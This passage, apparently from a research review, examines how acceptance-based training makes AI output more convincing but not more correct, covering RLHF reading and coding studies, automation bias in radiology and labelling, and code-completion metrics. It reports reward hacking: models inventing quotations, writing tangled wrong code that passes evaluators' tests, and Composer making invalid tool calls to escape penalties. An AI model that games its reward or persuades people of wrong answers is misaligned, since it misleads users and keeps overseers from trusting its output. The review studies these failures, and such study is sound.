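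The cut-off for acceptance matters more for programming than for reading. After training, evaluators gave more wrong reading answers 100% confidence, but their confidence in wrong programs mostly moved to 75%. A confidence-weighted measure would therefore probably show a smaller rise for programming.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether evaluators had put in less effort. Evaluators in the reading experiments used the full three minutes for both versions. Programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result did not depend on a few easily misled people.

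As a further control, they trained models with an outcome-based reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than it had under the original rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this reward had not improved the arguments. This supports the view that the original rewards taught the models to write convincing arguments for wrong answers, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the models could have gained.

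### How wrong answers became convincing

On a reading question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, both versions of the model chose the wrong option, that publishers would receive more money. The starting model argued for it in general terms. The trained model presented what looked like a long quotation from the article, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics, although a gain to the whole economy does not show that publishers would gain.

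Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other option. Its arguments sometimes also began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes in causal reasoning were harder to spot.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs weren't always closer to being correct. In one problem, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3%. But the starting model's program had its mistake in a short, clearly named function, where evaluators could easily find it. The trained model's program had no such function and was more tangled, so evaluators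 relied on their own tests, and it passed them all.

Training reduced the number of helper functions in the wrong programs and made their code more complex. The trained model was also less likely to write lines that would obviously crash on unusual inputs, and evaluators often looked for such lines first. Some of these changes affect what the program does as well as how it looks. A program that handles simple inputs correctly is partly right, even if the official standard counts it as wrong.

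Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. It identified bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise in training.

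### What the reading model couldn't see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and Carroll had co-written the study of chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings. The three had planned to build on the original experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

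But the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always answers B is right about half the time on two-option questions, close to the accuracy in the original study.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the training code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, a more capable model, judge whether each shortened passage still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it found that roughly 86–88% did not. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered well over 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passages.

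A model that answered perfectly whenever it had enough text and guessed otherwise would be right about 57% of the time. The starting model was already right about 52% of the time, so it had little room to improve. But a model could do somewhat better than 57% by using partial clues, and the control run with an outcome-based reward did raise correctness.

The reward model had even less information. Its input was the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the passage, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. A wrong answer with a good argument would usually score as well as a correct answer with an equally good one. Being right more often would therefore probably have added almost nothing to the model's reward, and the model could increase its reward mainly by improving its arguments.

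Chandna and colleagues say the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss what that implies.

### Training again with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three changes:

- Both the model and the reward model received the whole story.
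- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which couldn't take in such long texts.
- New prompts had the model reason before answering and told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story.

This time, accuracy rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to 50%. One training curve starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because unfinished answers counted as wrong. Some of the rise on that curve may therefore come from learning to finish answers, but this can't explain a final accuracy above 70%.

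To find out how much the missing text mattered, they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the passages again and removed the story from the reward model's input. Accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the difference between a model that learned the task and one that didn't.

But accuracy no longer fell during training, even with the text missing. The newer model or the new prompts must have prevented the fall, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. Each run with full stories needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. Chandna and colleagues argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappears with a different model or slightly more realistic prompts.

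That argument depends on their definition of reward hacking, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls. The acceptance gap can widen even if accuracy doesn't fall. In the original study, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and most of the increase in the gap came from higher acceptance. A model that stays at 50% accuracy while its arguments become more convincing wouldn't meet their definition, but it would have the same problem the human evaluators revealed. This run therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped becoming more persuasive.

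They also didn't collect any new human verdicts. They reason that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people. This seems plausible, but the false acceptance rate of their corrected model is unknown, and it could be high even if the acceptance gap were small.

The re-analysis covers one of the three original experiments. The task-specific reward model also lacked the passage, both when learning from human judgments and when scoring answers, so the same objection probably applies to it. The programming experiment had milder problems. It cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its result.

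### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published their re-analysis with a reply from the original authors, who say that flawed supervision was part of the design. They describe the study as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can examine it. They never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and they think the reward models differed enough from the human evaluators for the effect on people to count as unintended. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that researchers could disagree about where to draw the line.

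They also defend the set-up as realistic. Common training software truncates long inputs, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories do. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to represent people who don't have time to check a long article, and they cite earlier debate experiments in which the judges couldn't read the whole text.

The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The study's evaluators had the passage for three minutes and could look up a quotation, while the reward model couldn't check anything. In the earlier debate research, judges had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The description as a model organism also fits poorly with the original paper's statement that the behaviour emerged from a standard RLHF pipeline and innocuous practices.

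The argument about truncation is stronger, because developers do make such compromises, sometimes without noticing. If a company trained a model this way, its users would get the same convincing wrong answers. The human results are still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, but much weaker evidence that RLHF does this when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

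### When being right is out of reach

Suppose the developers of the lesion model accidentally crop every photograph so that most of the lesion is outside the frame, and train the model using a reward model that scores only its written reasons. Accuracy can't rise much, because the photographs don't contain the answer and the reward model can't favour correct calls without access to the lesion. Training can still make the reasons more convincing, so clinicians accept more calls while accuracy stays flat.

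The resulting gap would be real and could harm patients, but the use of clinicians' approval as a training signal would not be its main cause. Restoring the full photographs to both the model and the reward model might close most of the gap, even if training still rewarded the same clinicians' approval. Before blaming acceptance-based rewards, an auditor therefore has to know whether the model could have learned to give correct outputs and whether those outputs would have received higher rewards.

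Controls of this kind are often missing from research on AI misbehaviour. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique that Fluri co-supervised, argues that many such studies never test simpler explanations. In one example, models appeared to sabotage their own shutdown to preserve themselves, but later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

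The pattern can also have causes other than missing information. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using language-model judges given the whole problem and solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. The judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Even with the judge that was best at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, acceptance of the larger model's answers rose from 66% to 78% while accuracy stayed at 61%. In one solution this judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

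Wang also repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points of accuracy (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). It was therefore able to learn to be more accurate, and its accuracy stayed flat under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it may have failed to improve under the judges because of its own limits or a short training run. But training with the smallest of its judges lowered its accuracy from 33% to 2%.

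Accuracy also depended on how Wang sampled the answers. In the first 50 steps of training the larger model with a mid-sized judge, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points. When the model always chose the most likely next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the randomly sampled answers more like those the model gave when it always chose the most likely word. An auditor who compares acceptance of one kind of answer with accuracy on the other could therefore find a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

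When the judge can't be given the full text, another model may be able to supply what it lacks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this in training that used feedback from a weakened AI judge instead of people. The judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training when a second debater answered the first, and more reliable still when the first could reply. Accuracy on new problems improved in the same order. However, the first debater also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent in that reply.

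All of these judges were language models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the original study with new human evaluators. Liang and colleagues tested trained shopping assistants on people, but had no untrained assistant for comparison. A direct test would have people judge the corrected reading model's answers before and after training. Judging 250 answers from each version, at three minutes per answer, would take evaluators about 25 hours in total.

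## Experiments on people who see a prediction before judging

Training a predictor on people's acceptances can reward it for influencing them only if seeing an output changes the labels they give. Several experiments measure this effect without training a predictor on the acceptances. Researchers show people predictions, some of them wrong, and compare their labels with the correct answers or with the labels of people who saw no prediction.

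A clinician who sees the prediction "benign" before judging a lesion may agree with it because of anchoring, the tendency for judgements to move towards the first answer people see. The clinician may also agree to save effort, if rejecting the prediction means studying the photograph for longer or filling in a correction. Or the clinician may find the model's argument convincing.

Training can exploit arguments most directly, because some are more convincing than others and the reward favours those. If a call of "benign" sways clinicians equally however the model words it, better wording doesn't increase the reward, although some wrong calls will still end up as labels. The clinic mostly determines how much work it takes to reject a call, but a predictor can also make its outputs harder to check, like the tangled programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

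### Wrong suggestions on scans

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

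| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists therefore accepted at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions. The true figure may be lower, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested category could still choose another wrong one.

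These figures don't show how much the suggestions changed the ratings. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the radiologists would have misrated some of them anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares how nine readers judged 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With only nine readers split into three groups, the difference between groups could reflect a few individuals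 as well as experience.

A comparison without AI matters because people often make the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its answers. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it. A second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time. So if an auditor found that clinicians accepted 53% of a model's mistakes, the model might not have influenced them at all.

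### Labels that move towards the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions change a whole set of labels. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotes from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from New York about Covid and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, each in a different format:

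- a text list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted on the answer screen

Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, it chose 81–87% of them, depending on the format. All five people agreed with GPT-4's label 8% of the time in the control group and 38% of the time when the labels were already highlighted. These annotators agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions, and a majority vote can't remove that shared influence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the labels are reliable, although researchers often use agreement for that purpose.

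Schroeder and colleagues then used the crowd's labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a text list. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the change in the answer key. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its suggestions had influenced the key.

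GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. The control group labeled 4 of the 200 quotes as mentioning basing vaccine decisions on data. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions labeled 19 that way.

These labels depend on interpretation, so the study can't show whether the suggestions made them worse. Unaided crowdworkers often disagreed with one another, and a suggestion may have helped some workers notice something they would otherwise have missed. But a developer who measured accuracy against the influenced labels would underestimate the acceptance gap, as with the chart diagnoses in the lesion example.

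### A knee study with two answer keys

Labels can make a model look more helpful than it is, even when the people who gave them never saw its output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students decide whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student labelled all 50 once alone and once with an AI, with the two sessions 28 days apart and their order randomised. In the AI session, students gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score and a heatmap of the image, and then gave a final diagnosis.

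The X-rays and their labels came from a public repository. The researchers had trained the AI on other images from it, and chose the 50 so that the AI's output would match the labels on 35. By the same labels, students were 60.4% accurate alone and 65.3% accurate with the AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently, without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's predictions or the students' answers. After discussing their disagreements, they graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, students were 78.4% accurate alone and 80.8% with the AI. In the main analysis, this smaller gain could have been due to chance.

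The students' measured accuracy is far higher on the 27 images, but 21 of these show disease, so always answering "osteoarthritis" would score 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy knees, is a fairer measure. It rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, almost as large a gain as under the repository's labels. However, half of this measure depends on only six healthy knees.

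Most of the students' apparent gain from seeing the AI's predictions came from the 23 doubtful images, on which the panel couldn't say who was right. Measured against the repository's labels, students' accuracy rose by 7.7 points on those images after they saw the predictions, and by 2.5 points on the other 27. The AI had been trained on the repository's labels, and its predictions moved students' answers towards them.

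The choice of answer key also changes the acceptance gap. In the next table, a student accepts a call if their final diagnosis matches it. The rates are calculated from the study's counts of how often students agreed with right and wrong calls.

| Answer key | AI accuracy | Acceptance | Gap | False acceptance | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, all 50 images | 70% | 66.5% | −3.5 | 52% | 73% |
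| Panel, 27 clear images | 77.8% | 74.2% | −3.6 | 35% | 85% |
| Panel, doubtful images count as healthy | 70% | 66.5% | −3.5 | 46% | 75% |
| Panel, doubtful images count as diseased | 60% | 66.5% | +6.5 | 52% | 76% |

The students' answers are the same in every row, but the gap changes from negative to positive depending on how the auditor counts the doubtful knees, and the false acceptance rate ranges from 35% to 52%. Even on the 27 clear images, the false acceptance rate is 44% with the repository's labels and 35% with the panel's, because the panel found disease in five knees that the repository had labelled healthy.

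The panel's grades may be no more accurate than the repository's. Before discussion, its three members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also tended to give higher grades than the repository. The study therefore shows that the conclusion depends on the answer key, but not which key is faulty.

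Baltay and colleagues also checked whether the AI had learned the repository's mistakes, because students who copied those mistakes from the AI would score as correct. The AI agreed with the repository no more often on the images the panel disputed (17 of 28) than on the others (18 of 22). But the researchers had fixed the AI's mix of errors when they selected the images, so this check is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

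### How far an estimate moves

A yes-or-no diagnosis shows influence only when someone changes their answer. Numerical estimates can also show partial movement towards a suggestion. One common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggested estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the AI estimate had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely.

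Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. The researchers predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's, using a statistical model related to the weight of advice. The AI's estimate counted for almost as much as the expert's own, and for more when the expert had limited time. Experts replaced correct first estimates with wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent.

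Some of this apparent anchoring might have occurred without the AI. An expert who estimates the same image twice will give somewhat different answers, and a good second estimate will tend to resemble the AI's because both depend on the same cells. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how much of the movement this explains.

Moving towards a suggestion can also be sensible. The average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either one, and averaging gives the suggestion a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave advice a weight of only about 0.3. Anchoring becomes a problem for training when people move as far towards wrong suggestions as towards correct ones, so researchers need to measure the two kinds of movement separately.

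### The work of disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Everyone checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong.

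People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, as the researchers had predicted. They accepted more of both the wrong and the correct figures, so the false and true acceptance rates both rose. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, true acceptance must have risen more than false acceptance to produce a 2-point gain in accuracy. If false acceptance rose by 3 points, for example, true acceptance must have risen by about 9.

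The extra work seems to have discouraged mistaken rejections as well as justified ones. It also raised acceptance without any change in the suggestions.

About a week before the task, some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Sceptics, however, rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the participants may explain these differences.

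Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect. Dratsch and colleagues had started with ten correct suggestions to build trust, but didn't test whether this made a difference.

Everyone in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how accurate people would have been without them. It also measures only the effort of rejecting a suggestion, but people can save effort earlier by looking less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The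 radiologists also looked at these cases less. They may have been saving effort, or believed the AI and seen no reason to keep looking.

Time spent is similarly hard to interpret. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 78 seconds with a text list. They adopted most of the suggestions without saving any time, which seems to count against saving effort as their reason. But they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may have hidden any time saved.

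### What a justification adds

To measure the effect of an argument, researchers have to keep the suggested answer the same and vary what accompanies it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) does this with 308 people and factual questions that each have two answers to choose from. Participants saw a response from a fictional AI before answering. The researchers randomised whether the AI's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it listed sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

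| AI response | When the AI was correct | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than correct ones when they saw the answer alone. This is partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so participants often already believed the wrong answer. The 78.2% therefore doesn't measure the AI's influence, but the differences between rows show what the explanations and sources added.

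Averaged over responses with and without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. Sources were more useful because, when there was no explanation, they increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could find out that the AI was wrong. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

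Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and with only three such questions, other differences between the questions may have contributed to the difference in acceptance. Still, the result suggests that making arguments more consistent could raise false acceptance considerably, and Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made their reading model's arguments more consistent.

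Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, kept the suggested answer the same and changed who argued for it. People took a quiz with two options per question while chatting with either another person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them.

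Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a person did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a person did. Both kinds of persuader promoted the same answers, so anchoring on the answer alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference. The researchers' analysis of the messages suggests that Claude was more convincing because it expressed more conviction. Its advantage may not last, because people became less likely to follow Claude as they answered more questions.

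Experts may respond to justifications differently. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But their response to the AI depended heavily on how they rated the passages:

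| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI correct: adopted the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician correct, AI wrong: abandoned the correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

These differences are large, but they don't prove that the passages persuaded the physicians. A physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read the passages more generously and been readier to switch. Every physician saw the passages, so the study can't show how many would have switched after seeing the answer alone. Looking at the question a second time might also have changed some answers. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust. This suggests that people sometimes respond more to the presence of evidence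 than to its content.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or to see GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The formats were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI.

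When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 25–31% with little or no explanation, and 63–80% with the list of five. The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. The list and the step-by-step reasoning were both around 200 words long, so length alone can't explain the difference. A detailed argument doesn't always make experts accept more mistakes, perhaps because radiologists can check each step against the scan.

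However, GPT-4's diagnoses varied by format, so the groups saw different mistakes. It was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the short format and 65% with the list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians saw a model's answer before its reasoning. When the answer was biased, seeing the reasoning didn't undo the harm to their diagnoses.

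### Which comparisons separate the effects

Asking people why they changed their minds gives only a rough answer, because they don't always know what influenced them. Someone anchored by a suggestion may honestly report having noticed something new. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a reading after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, they mostly cited trust in the AI.

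Experimental comparisons are more informative, provided that each one includes both correct and wrong suggestions:

| Comparison | What a difference in labels measures | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion or a bare suggestion | The combined effect of anchoring and saving effort | How much each contributes |
| A person's answer before and after a suggestion | Movement after the person has already done the work of judging | Whether the person anchored or sensibly used good advice |
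| The same suggestion, easy or laborious to reject | Saving effort when rejecting | Whether people also looked less carefully |
| The same suggestion, with or without an argument | The argument, including its length and appearance | Whether the reasoning itself convinced people |
| The same suggestion, with a sound or a flawed argument of equal length | The content of the argument | Whether the effect depends on expertise |

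Asking people for a first answer before they see the prediction helps separate anchoring from effort, but it can also change how they respond to the prediction. Some may defend their first answer because they have committed to it. Researchers can test for this by asking only a random half of participants for a first answer.

The effects can also interact. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted sale prices with help from an AI. Their predictions tended to be closer to the AI's when they saw a standard explanation of how much each feature had contributed to the price, but not when they saw a modified explanation. An explanation may therefore strengthen anchoring on a number even if nobody finds its reasoning convincing. Researchers would have to compare a real explanation with an equally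 long one that gives no relevant reasons to detect this.

Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment for citations. It would show physicians correct and wrong answers, each with passages that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it, or with no passages at all. If physicians accepted wrong answers more often with passages that only matched the topic than with no passages, this would show that the appearance of evidence is enough to mislead them.

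## Acceptance and accuracy in deployed systems

The experiments on people mostly used items with known answers. Companies that train predictors or choose between versions based on users' verdicts collect far more acceptances but rarely find out which accepted outputs were correct. The table compares four kinds of deployed system.

| System | What counts as acceptance | Possible resolved outcome | What has been published |
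|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | A programmer presses Tab | Whether the code works | Acceptance only |
| AI notes on social media posts | Raters with different views call a note helpful | Whether the note's claims are true | Acceptance, plus individual errors that journalists found |
| ChatGPT | A user gives a thumbs-up | Whether the answer is true or the advice works | A description of the failure, without rates |
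| AI-written clinical text | An AI judge passes the text | What physicians find, or what happens to patients | Both verdicts and physicians' ratings, on test cases |

### Code that programmers accept

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. In the simplified reward that Jain describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

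expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p is above 25%, so training favours showing only suggestions above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Above the threshold, the reward keeps rising with p, so a faulty suggestion can receive a higher reward than a working one, as the wrong prediction did in the melanoma example.

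The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jain treats a low accept rate as a sign of too many incorrect suggestions, but reports no separate measure of correctness. Suppose programmers accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, about the rate in a study of GitHub Copilot cited by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. A relative increase of 28% would bring this to 38.4%. Very different changes could produce a rise of that size:

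| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model withholds suggestions that programmers would have rejected | 30 of 100 accepted | 30 of 79 accepted (38.0%) |
| The code is correct more often | 50% accuracy | 71% accuracy |
| Programmers accept more of the wrong code | 10% false acceptance | 27% false acceptance |

The last two rows assume a true acceptance rate of 50% and are otherwise unchanged. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions would look identical in both cases.

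The published figures suggest that withholding explains much of the rise. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, assuming they used the editor equally often. The suggestions shown may also have become more accurate, if most of the withheld ones were wrong. But programmers could also have accepted fewer correct suggestions and more wrong ones while the total stayed almost the same.

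The accept rate also depends on who is using the editor. Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 suggestions that developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected. Their model predicted whether a developer would accept a suggestion before it appeared, with 92% accuracy on a balanced set. Two of its most important inputs were the editor's version and how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. A company could therefore raise its accept rate by showing fewer suggestions to people who usually reject them. Accepted suggestions also tended to come from older versions of the editor, although newer versions generally used newer models. The newer models may have been worse, or different people may have been using them.

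Accepting a suggestion isn't always a final decision either. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of how students use code completion, students accepted a suggestion by typing it out in 71 cases and immediately changed it in 53 of these. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) notes that acceptance correlates strongly with how productive programmers feel, which is different from whether their code works. Asking users directly may not help much. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 very active users after a week-long trial. Only 25 replied, and 22 of them had noticed no difference in quality.

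Jackson and colleagues tracked whether edits by Composer, Cursor's coding agent, stayed in the codebase, which comes closer to measuring an outcome. This measure improved by 2.28% over the previous version, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But a faulty edit also stays if nobody notices the fault. Cursor runs automated tests on each new checkpoint before release, which gives it some evidence that doesn't depend on users' reactions.

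Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer avoided bad rewards without writing better code. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it was not penalised for those failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. An auditor who looked only at how often users kept Composer's edits could have mistaken the drop in edits for an improvement, so the number of attempted edits matters too.

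### What happens to accepted code later

Researchers have begun to track what happens to AI-written code after people accept it, mostly by studying pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, and developers accept it by merging it.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests by five coding agents and by people for 30 days. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each fix corrected something the original change had introduced. Such fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' merged requests and 2.34% of the human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Cursor's agent was one of the five, but only about eight of its 153 requests with a full 30 days of follow-up received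 such a fix, too few to compare it reliably with the others.

A fix is good evidence that something was wrong, but many faults take longer than 30 days to surface. The agents may also have made repairs easier. The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, and some of these may have corrected small faults that a person would have left alone.

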